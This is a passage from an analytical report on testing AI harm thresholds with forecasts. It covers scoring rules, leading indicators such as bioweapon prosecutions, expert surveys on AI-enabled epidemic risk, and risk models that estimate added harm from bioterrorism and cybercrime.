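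The logarithmic score is the better rule for harm forecasts, but it makes accurate verdicts more important. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that if a fixed share of the recorded answers is wrong, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by avoiding extreme probabilities, even ones they believe. Wrong verdicts also weaken the evidence. Suppose that in 1% of years without a qualifying epidemic, the judges mistakenly record one, perhaps by blaming people for a natural outbreak. A recorded epidemic should then multiply the odds by only 1.9, compared with 5 if the judges were perfect.

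### What pooling adds

Pooling forecasts helps if it raises the expected number of events. Suppose thirty thresholds each have an independent forecast that gives a 10% chance of some harm if the dangers are real and a 2% chance if not. The expected number of events is then 3 if the dangers are real and 0.6 if not. If no harm occurs, the likelihood ratio is about 0.08, and a 50% probability that the dangers are real falls to 7%. This result applies to the group, though, so one badly placed threshold could go unnoticed among 29 good ones. If the forecasts share an assumption, such as very fast AI progress, they may also all fail together, and the absence of harm would then be much weaker evidence.

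Splitting one forecast into pieces does not help, because the expected number of events stays the same. A worldwide risk of 1.5% divided among a hundred countries is still 1.5% in total. Serafini and colleagues show how much data it can take to tell two forecasts apart, using a simulated map of 10,000 cells. One forecast gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gives a third of that, so they expect about ten and about three active cells. The Brier and logarithmic scores did not clearly favor either forecast about 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the score and on which forecast was true. Serafini and colleagues recommend checking whether the expected data could separate two forecasts before looking at any of the data. Harm forecasters can do that check in an afternoon and should publish the result.

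The scoring rule also needs to be chosen beforehand. Serafini and colleagues tested a score, based on a betting game, that seismologists had used to rank forecasts. One version scores each forecast by betting it against a fixed reference forecast. When the reference was far too high and the higher of two forecasts was exactly right, this version picked the lower one a third of the time and the higher one almost never. It rewarded forecasts for being below the reference, however far below the truth they were.

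Questions about rare events should have their own score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a set of 50 questions about events with a 5% chance and 50 questions that are close to coin tosses. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses on the rest gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1. A harm forecaster's record on elections and interest rates could therefore hide a complete lack of skill at the questions that matter for a threshold.

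### An indicator that can fail

More frequent events make a test much quicker. Suppose a forecast uses a leading indicator, such as prosecutions for trying to make a biological weapon in a listed group of countries. With invented numbers, the forecast is six a year if the danger is real and two if not. If events are independent, the likelihood ratio for a count of k is 3^k × e^(−4), where 3 is the ratio of the two expected counts and 4 is their difference. Two prosecutions in the first year give a ratio of 9 × 0.0183, or about 0.165, which lowers a 50% probability that the danger is real to 14%.

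| Prosecutions in the year | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 6 | 13 | 93% |

A second year with two prosecutions would take the odds below 3%, which is stronger evidence against the danger than 250 years without an epidemic would give. Four prosecutions, the midpoint between the two forecasts, would be slight evidence for the danger, which few people would guess without calculating it. If nobody had done the calculation beforehand, both sides could claim a count of three or four as support.

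Feynman argued that if the chance of losing a Shuttle was not tiny, flights should show troubles and near failures, and NASA's flights had shown them. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman pointed out that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. A failed biological attack could cause the same argument, with one side calling it a near miss and the other calling it proof that such attacks are too hard. Forecasters should state beforehand how they would classify such a failure and how much it would change the odds.

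### Why a record might be quiet

A low count is evidence against a threshold only if other causes of a low count are unlikely. There are at least five explanations for a quiet record:

- **Safeguards worked.** The model could have helped attackers, but filters, identity checks or the police stopped them.
- **Few people tried.** The model would help anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe, but hardly anyone did.
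- **Events went unseen.** Attempts happened, but nobody discovered them, or governments kept them secret.
- **The lag is long.** Attackers need years to learn, plan and gather materials, so harm will come later.
- **The threshold was too low.** Models at this level do not help enough to matter, and the danger begins at a higher level, if at all.

Only the last explanation means the threshold is in the wrong place. The main harm would be absent under all five, but other outcomes would differ, and the forecast can record those differences.

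| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Developers block serious attempts in about the forecast number; harm rises where people use equally able models without safeguards |
| Few people tried | Trials show that the model helps a great deal, but investigations and blocked requests stay near their baselines |
| Events went unseen | Court files and later inquiries add many cases to the original list |
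| The lag is long | Attempts rise by the stated year, then failed attacks, and the main harm only after that |
| The threshold was too low | People try with unprotected models and succeed no more often than people without them |

Developers hold much of the evidence for the first row. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) notes that Anthropic blocked these conversations voluntarily. The cases are consistent with safeguards preventing harm, but research that could support a weapon is not the same as an attempt to build one. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without a forecast of how many to expect. Finding five serious cases would be informative to a developer that had predicted either fifty or none.

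Whether anyone tries to cause harm depends on motive, which a capability test cannot measure. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a gap between people who have the skill to cause such harm and people who want to. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people whom AI could equip. If he is right, attempts should rise once capable models are widely available without safeguards. If attempts stay flat and trials still show a large uplift, the threshold correctly marks a dangerous ability, but the expected harm is small because it equals the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success.

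Undetected events can reverse a verdict. Suppose the forecast of six against two refers to all attempts, and the police discover only half of them. The expected numbers of discovered cases are then three and one, and a count of two gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Those two cases would now raise even odds to 55% instead of cutting them to 14%. The simplest solution is to forecast recorded events instead of all attempts. Judges can also estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent lists. If a police list has ten cases, a journalists' list has eight, and four cases appear on both, the journalists found 40% of the police cases. Their eight cases are then probably about 40% of the total, which suggests 20 cases, of which 14 appear on at least one list. This works badly if both lists miss the same kind of case, as they would with secret ones.

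A lag before harm appears is the easiest excuse to invent after the deadline. If the forecast says that attacks will not begin for three years, the first three years without attacks have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they are not evidence for or against the threshold. This is legitimate if the forecast included the lag from the start. If forecasters instead add three years each time the deadline passes, the forecast can never fail. A yearly schedule prevents this and lets people check the earlier stages before the main harm is due.

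The two hardest explanations to tell apart are that safeguards worked and that the threshold was too low, because both predict little harm wherever developers comply. The best evidence comes from equally capable models that people can use without safeguards, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If those models circulate for years, attackers try to use them, and harm stays at the baseline, the safeguards on other models cannot be the reason.

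### From small events to large ones

The main weakness of this approach is that frequent small events may be weak evidence about rare large ones. Prosecutions could stay at two a year while one well-funded and secretive group prepares a catastrophe. The forecast should allow for this. Suppose there is a 40% chance that prosecutions would stay at two a year even if the danger is real, because the dangerous people are not the ones who get caught. Two prosecutions in the first year then give a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, compared with 14% without this allowance. Because the link between prosecutions and catastrophe is weak, further years at two can never push the ratio below 0.4 or the probability below 29%.

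The link between smaller and larger harms is stronger in some subjects than in others, and the evidence from terrorism is somewhat encouraging. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attacks of September 11, 2001 from the data, fitted curves to the sizes of the remaining large attacks, and estimated an 11% to 35% chance that the period would contain an attack that large. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, yet the smaller attacks suggested that such an event was not especially unlikely. The result held when they separated attacks by type of weapon or ended the record in 1998. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to critics, they suggested that much less severe attacks may be enough to estimate the chance of large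 ones accurately.

Clauset and Woodard's method extrapolates about sixfold beyond the data, and forecasting a biological catastrophe requires extrapolating much further. In the best-known of their curves, the chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls about 25-fold each time that number rises tenfold. The fitted slope is uncertain, so the true factor might be anywhere from 20 to 32. This uncertainty matters little over one tenfold increase, but going from 10 deaths to 100,000 takes four, so estimates of how much rarer the larger attack is range from about 160,000 times to a million times. Other curves fitted the data about as well and can give different answers. Clauset and Woodard warn that choosing the wrong curve can badly underestimate the risk of large events, and that the lack of tested models of how attacks come about is a particular problem for chemical, biological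 and nuclear weapons.

Biological attacks also may not follow any such curve, because an epidemic, unlike a bomb, keeps spreading by itself. The step from a failed attack to a hundred thousand deaths could therefore be sudden. AI might change the pattern too, by helping attackers with the steps whose difficulty used to keep attacks small. The record of small attacks from before 2023 would then be a poor guide to large ones afterwards, which is the situation a threshold is meant to detect.

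People who disagree about AI risk also expect little from early signs. After eight weeks of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on existential risk from AI, the median estimate was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best indicators concerned research on controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems harmfully seeking power. For at least half of each group, the institute could find a question whose answer would be at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens. The worried group said it would be somewhat less concerned if evaluators had still not found certain dangerous abilities by 2030, so the absence of a warning sign counts for something even with them, but not for much.

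An epidemic in the next decade is a nearer target than extinction by 2100, so indicators for biological harm should do better, particularly if they measure steps that an attacker cannot avoid. An attack requires someone to try, and every attempt might be discovered, so counts of attempts should be more closely linked to catastrophe than general measures such as the number of people who use AI for biology. Someone still has to judge how close the link is, so a harm forecast should include its own version of the 40% figure along with the indicator. A critic who thinks the true figure is 80% would then know that the indicator could never lower a 50% probability below 44%.

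## Surveys of experts and superforecasters on AI-enabled biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a survey released by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, is the closest thing yet to a published harm forecast for a biological threshold. It is the source of the yearly epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5%. In the survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models reached particular levels of ability. A model had already reached one of those levels by the time the study came out, so the forecast for that level now applies.

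### Who took part and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most had a doctorate. The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

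Participants considered thirteen scenarios in which AI models had achieved a particular result by early 2026. One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Biosecurity researchers pay attention to the test because this kind of troubleshooting is hard to learn from textbooks. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Some of the other scenarios produced increases of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

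In two more scenarios, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to carry out a demanding laboratory task. The median expert estimated a risk of 1.25% in the 50% scenario. The institute then asked participants to assume two sets of safeguards as well. The most advanced models would be proprietary, so outsiders could not download them, and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. With both in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, so the experts expected the safeguards to remove about 90% of the added risk.

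The experts gave a higher estimate for the test score (1.5%) than for half of all non-experts succeeding at a hard laboratory task (1.25%), even though the test score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone cause harm and the laboratory result would be direct evidence. With only 46 experts, the difference could easily be noise. But one would expect the laboratory result to get a much higher estimate. The lack of such a gap suggests that many participants reacted to every scenario in the same way, by concluding that AI was further along than they had thought and that the risk must therefore be above 1%. If so, the survey is decent evidence that experts think capable AI matters, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to put a threshold, because that requires forecasts that differ between levels of ability. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is more encouraging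 because its forecasts did differ. The median forecaster put the risk at 0.3%, 0.7% or 1.3% depending on whether 5%, 25% or 50% of novices with AI could do a set of laboratory tasks.

### A condition that came true early

The median participant did not expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute established this with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped build the test. Models had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, which concerned long written questions about biological threats.

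An error of more than five years is large, but it does not necessarily mean that the harm forecasts are as far off. Virologists have no special reason to be good at predicting how fast AI will improve on a test, which is a different skill from predicting epidemics. Forecasters also do not always underrate AI, so the harm forecasts cannot be corrected by assuming that they do. When the institute asked a later panel to predict the results of a laboratory trial, most people expected AI to help novices much more than it did.

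The forecast dates also affect what the 0.3% means. The institute calls it a baseline, but participants gave it without any condition, so it includes whatever chance they saw of AI becoming dangerous by 2028. Suppose one person gives the condition a probability p, and thinks that the risk is 1.5% if it holds and r if it doesn't. Their overall forecast must then be

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

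Even if r were zero, p could not exceed 20%, which fits with most people expecting the result after 2030. If p was 10%, r would be 0.17%, which is nearer to a true baseline and means that AI multiplied this person's estimate of the risk by nine, not five. Medians across a group need not obey the equation exactly. The lower baseline hardly makes the forecast easier to test, because ten years without an epidemic would have a likelihood ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.89.

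A consistent forecaster who learns that a condition holds should adopt the forecast they gave for that condition, unless they have also learned something else relevant. The median expert's risk for 2028 should therefore have risen to about 1.5% after April 2025. There is some evidence that it didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, which began after August 2025, covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they knew the result of the laboratory trial. Their forecasts were this low even though the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage but killed fewer than 100,000 people.

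These were different people, which may be the whole explanation. Some may not have known about o3's result, or may have assumed that the big companies' safeguards would hold. Others may have known about the result and no longer found it alarming. That last possibility is worrying for anyone who sets thresholds, because if a test result looks dangerous in advance but ordinary once it has happened, people will always place the danger just beyond what models can currently do. Asking the original 46 experts the same question again would be inexpensive and would help settle the matter.

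### How close it comes to a checkable forecast

The institute published a number, a date, a size of harm and a testable condition more than two years before the period in question. Few claims about AI risk include all four, but the survey still has several gaps compared with a full harm forecast.

| Field | In the July 2025 survey | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A named test and a clear standard for passing it | The safeguards to assume in each capability scenario |
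| Outcome | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Separate forecasts for attacks and accidents |
| Period | 2028 | Several years, each with its own forecast |
| Causal role | AI need not be involved | A panel's estimate of AI's part in any event |
| Baseline | 0.3%, including some risk from AI | The risk if AI makes no difference |
| Safeguards | 0.4% with both sets of measures | A forecast for partial safeguards |
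| Leading indicators | None | Smaller events, with numbers and dates |

The most serious problem is that the forecast outcome includes epidemics unrelated to AI. The institute's definition of "human-caused", as spelled out in the later survey, covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. If a pathogen escaped in 2028 from a laboratory that had never used AI and killed 150,000 people, the event would count. It would raise the probability that the AI danger is real from 50% to 83%, exactly as an AI-assisted attack would. With a single event, comparing two forecasts of all epidemics can therefore give a confident but wrong answer. Judges might also disagree about whether the epidemic was human-caused, as scientists and intelligence agencies have long disagreed about the origin of Covid-19.

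The other likely result is that 2028 passes without an epidemic, which would be very weak evidence. It would lower a 50% probability that the danger is real only to 49.7%. The survey includes no smaller harms to check instead, because all thirteen scenarios concern what AI can do and the epidemic is the only harm it covers. Asking participants to also forecast how many people would be charged in 2026 with trying to make a biological weapon, both if a model had matched the virologists and if none had, would have fixed much of this, because the result could be checked early in 2027.

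The institute's summary lists safeguards for the scenario with the 0.4% estimate, but includes no instruction about what safeguards to assume in the capability scenarios. For the 1.5% estimate, participants who imagined models with good filters would have been answering a different question from those who imagined models with none. The scenario with safeguards is also slightly confusing, because participants had to suppose that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory task and that protections were then in place. It is not obvious how the non-experts got the help if the protections work.

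Current conditions match neither version of the forecast. Leading companies have put strong biology safeguards on their newest models, but other developers release open-weight models, which trail the best proprietary ones by months. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening of DNA orders compulsory in the United States, but the survey's condition was a legal requirement in all the major economies. The forecast that applies to 2028 therefore probably lies between 0.4% and 1.5%, and without a rule for partial safeguards, people can choose whichever end suits them.

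### Whether anyone can forecast a 1% risk

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore forecasts of this kind. They describe three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or rely on a trustworthy theory, which is part of how astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. A forecaster with neither must rely on judgement and point to a good record on other questions. They find no similar events and no theory for human extinction caused by AI, and they argue that a good record on elections or wars does not justify a forecast of extinction.

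They address extinction, which is harder to forecast than an epidemic. Epidemics happen often, laboratories have accidents, and a few groups have tried to use biological weapons, so forecasters have past cases to start from. Using those cases to forecast an AI-assisted attack with 100,000 deaths is still mostly a matter of judgement, so the argument about track records applies here too.

To show how little a track record can prove, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too, except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second forecaster would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first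 forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and the luck of who gets which questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation reduces the number of questions needed to about 100,000 on either score. If the organisers also use only questions whose true probability is below 1%, it falls to about a thousand. No tournament has time for a thousand careful forecasts from each person, but a programme that ran for several years might, and the questions could come from any field with rare events and good records, such as industrial accidents or bank failures. The skill is therefore measurable in principle, but that doesn't mean a superforecaster's record on ordinary questions has already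 measured it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push forecasters to exaggerate. The logarithmic score penalizes understating a risk much more than overstating one, so an unsure forecaster will report a number near the high end of their range. This is less of a distortion than it sounds. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% should report the average, 0.37%, which is close to the top of the range. That average is their honest estimate, and reporting it gives them the best expected score.

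They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, and object only to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers nobody can explain. Their objection therefore applies to a halt agreement that governments enforce, but not to a threshold that a developer sets for itself. Such an agreement would impose large burdens on people who never accepted the forecast, and they would be entitled to more justification than a median from 46 experts. But a government that adopts a threshold without any number is still acting on somebody's judgement of the risk, and citizens would find that judgement harder to challenge.

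One reason to trust the comparison between 0.3% and 1.5% more than either number alone is that overstating every small risk threefold doesn't change the ratio between a person's forecasts. The comparison is still unreliable if people raise their estimates by about the same amount whatever the scenario, and the similar answers to quite different scenarios suggest that some did.

### Spread, wording and recruitment

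A median does not show how widely forecasters disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The July 2025 study gives a 95% confidence interval around each median, but that measures how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagree.

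When forecasts vary this widely, the averaging method matters as much as the opinions. Suppose five invented forecasters give probabilities of 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, which match the median and quartiles of the later survey. Their median is 0.3%, their mean is about 1.3%, and their geometric mean, which many forecasting researchers prefer for small probabilities, is about 0.09%. The mean is more than ten times the geometric mean. All three methods are defensible, so anyone registering a harm forecast should name the averaging rule in advance and publish the individual forecasts, anonymously if the forecasters prefer.

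Wording can change answers even more. Alongside the 2022 existential-risk tournament, its organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Wording should affect experts with settled views much less, and superforecasters are used to thinking in both formats. A careful survey would still give each version of the question to half the panel, since a large gap between the halves would suggest that the answers depended on the format.

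MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how much survey results can differ when the format changes. The team asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and for 18 of those risks, their mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%. The mean for weapons and cyberattacks, which the team treated as one category, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take sensible precautions. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, seven times the institute's median for a human-caused epidemic.

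Much of that gap comes from the MIT survey's design rather than from what the experts believe about biology. The MIT category covers far more than epidemics, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The survey also asked experts to divide their probability among five levels of severity, the highest being catastrophic, so an expert with no idea who spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. It also reports means, which a few very worried people can pull up. The survey may be a fair guide to which risks experts rank highest, but nobody could check in 2030 whether the 10% figures were right, especially for outcomes like a collapse of democratic norms.

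Survey results also depend on who agrees to take part. The institute invited about 1,500 experts to its July 2025 survey and told them to expect between 5 and 15 hours of work. About 3% finished. Biologists who found the subject far-fetched had little reason to spend that long on it, so the sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI and biology. Some of those who know most, such as people who have worked on secret defence programmes, may not have been free to answer, and it is hard to guess how their absence would affect the estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites an informal poll with a similar problem, taken at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The paper warns that the estimates were probably unreliable, because the organisers had not allowed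 for who chose to respond and had not trained the respondents to give calibrated probabilities.

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. This is a partial check on the experts' estimates, since the institute picked the superforecasters for accuracy and not for an interest in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would discount this agreement because they think forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. They also warn that later forecasters may drift towards a published median, which is a reason for caution about the later panel's 0.3%, because the July 2025 study had already published the same figure. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti used an explicit model to estimate 0.15% to 1.0% a year, which is in the same range, but Righetti also co-wrote the July 2025 study.

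A short follow-up would show how much recruitment matters. The organisers could ask a random sample of the people who declined to take part for a single forecast, the 2028 risk, and pay them for ten minutes of their time. If their median were 0.02%, readers would know to treat 0.3% as the view of a concerned minority. If it were 0.3%, the low response rate would matter much less.

### The 2026 panel

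The newest surveys cover AI risk more generally. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

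This question avoids two weaknesses of the July 2025 survey. It counts only events driven by AI, and its minimum death toll is 2,000 times lower, so people will learn something from it within a decade. But it has little to do with a biological threshold. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, next to transport accidents.

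The same panel also forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the people alive. It considered slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, the same fivefold increase that the biosecurity experts gave for the virology test. The increase is proportionally larger for the period up to 2030, from 0.08% to 1%. These forecasters connect more capable AI with more harm, but a developer cannot test a new model against either description and so cannot attach the forecasts to a threshold as they stand.

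Recent work on AI and biology has mostly forecast what AI will be able to do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative drew on discussions with 21 experts in late 2025 to predict AI abilities in biology over the next three years. A survey meant to test a biological threshold could borrow the best parts of this work. It would ask about small biological incidents in which AI played a part, year by year from 2027, and condition its forecasts on results that developers already measure before they release a model.

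## Risk models that turn a crossed threshold into expected harm

A survey forecast, such as the 1.5% yearly risk of an epidemic, is a median of private judgements, so readers cannot see the assumptions behind it. A risk model makes its assumptions visible because an analyst divides a danger into steps, estimates a number for each, and multiplies the numbers to get the expected harm. The difference between the results with and without the AI capability is a forecast of the harm that the capability adds.

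Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and take $1 million from each victim. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm becomes $180 million. The extra attempts alone would add $50 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $20 million. The remaining $10 million comes from the two changes combined. In models with more steps, these combined effects can be a large part of the estimated increase.

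People can check a forecast of expected harm against records only if the harm happens often enough. With 180 successful frauds a year, the recorded total should be close to the forecast. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, so people have to check the steps of the risk model instead.

### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Luca Righetti built a model of this kind in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only the risk that one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The July 2025 survey covered larger epidemics from any human cause, including accidents, so its figures are not directly comparable.

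Righetti's threshold has two parts. A randomised trial would have to show that AI raises the share of people with science degrees who can complete a demanding virology task in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. Judges appointed by the US national security community would also have to rate the attack plans that such people write with AI as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where AI changes an estimate.

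| Parameter | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | People with a science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside one | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
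| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Multiplying the first five rows in each column and adding the three results gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each parameter from a range, and reported the medians. The yearly chance rises from 0.15% (with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). At the value that US agencies put on a life, the additional 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year.

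Because the parameters are public, readers can find mistakes that they couldn't find in the reasoning behind a survey answer. Righetti's published table labels the third row as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation only works if it is the share who succeed. The summary version gives 33% for the two larger groups, while the detailed version gives 26%, which fits the results better. Neither mistake matters much.

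A more important problem is that the "expected" deaths are medians, which is why 0.15% of 2.5 million does not equal 2,000. An expected value is a mean, and a few enormous simulated results can pull the mean far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal curve, the usual shape for a product of uncertain numbers, intervals this wide imply means of roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it, and mean yearly chances of an epidemic of about 0.35% and 2.6%. Someone who shares Righetti's beliefs and must register one probability for next year should therefore register 2.6%.

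Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. Each estimated the parameters, saw the model's results, and then gave a final judgement that could differ from them. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's. They put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths at 2,000 without AI (100 to 68,000) and 8,000 with it (550 to 250,000). The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's, but some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter still did not overlap.

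### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

Only one change in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates, comes directly from the trial that defines the threshold. The others are Righetti's judgements about what else would happen. If AI could help graduates this much, it would probably help PhD biologists too, and more people might try if they knew it worked. Adding the changes one at a time, using the central estimates, shows how much each contributes.

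| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhD biologists' success also doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Science graduates and other people also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial's result would account for about a third of the increase, and the guess that more people would try accounts for nearly half. Even if a developer ran the trial perfectly and found exactly ten points, it would have little evidence for most of the forecast harm.

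Even the measured third involves a large assumption, because the model carries the ten points over unchanged from trial participants to attackers. But the trial lasts three months, and Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of work would keep going for three. The second part of the threshold, on attack plans, does not change any number in the table, because Righetti assumes that better planning would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the additional people who get that far. As a result, Righetti gives no forecast for an AI model that passes only the laboratory part, which is quite likely to happen.

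The guess about how many people would try can be checked by counting attempts. Multiplying the first row by the fourth gives the number of people who would attempt this each year, about 2.6 worldwide without AI and 5.2 with it, if people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. Most of these attempts would be hopeless. If investigators found every attempt and the count stayed at 2.6 a year, the evidence against a doubling would reach 20 to 1 in about four years. If they found half, it would take about eight years. A lack of epidemics would take centuries to provide equally strong evidence.

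The same figures imply about 26 attempts in a decade without any help from AI. Anyone who knows of far fewer has reason to lower that parameter or to think that most attempts go unseen. Righetti considers the parameter one of the weakest in the model and notes that security agencies may have private data on it.

In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because Righetti assumes an epidemic would kill four times as many people. A forecast for this higher threshold would have to cover the size of epidemics as well as their number.

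### $68 billion of added cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues did the same kind of multiplication for cybercrime. They divided a baseline of $500 billion a year among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much additional harm each would cause if the public could use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Their estimates total $67.9 billion a year.

| Kind of attack | Baseline | Added by AI | Increase |
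|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, fraud, common malware, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion | 19% |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion | 12% |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including on infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.3% |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 14% |

An AI model crosses their proposed threshold if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier models never did. But a model that fails every time would still add $49.9 billion in this calculation, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. Crossing the threshold adds about $6 billion at GPT-5.5's level and $18 billion at Mythos Preview's. Anterola and colleagues say that their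 threshold is based on the change from no successes to some and does not depend on the dollar figures. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the $67.9 billion cannot show whether the threshold is in the right place. To test a threshold's position, a forecast has to compare an AI model just above it with one just below it, as well as with no AI at all.

The estimate also leaves out defensive uses of AI. A model that can find weaknesses for criminals can also find them for the companies that need to fix them. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature in the area covered by the first row of the table. If defenders cancelled 75% of the added harm in that row, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

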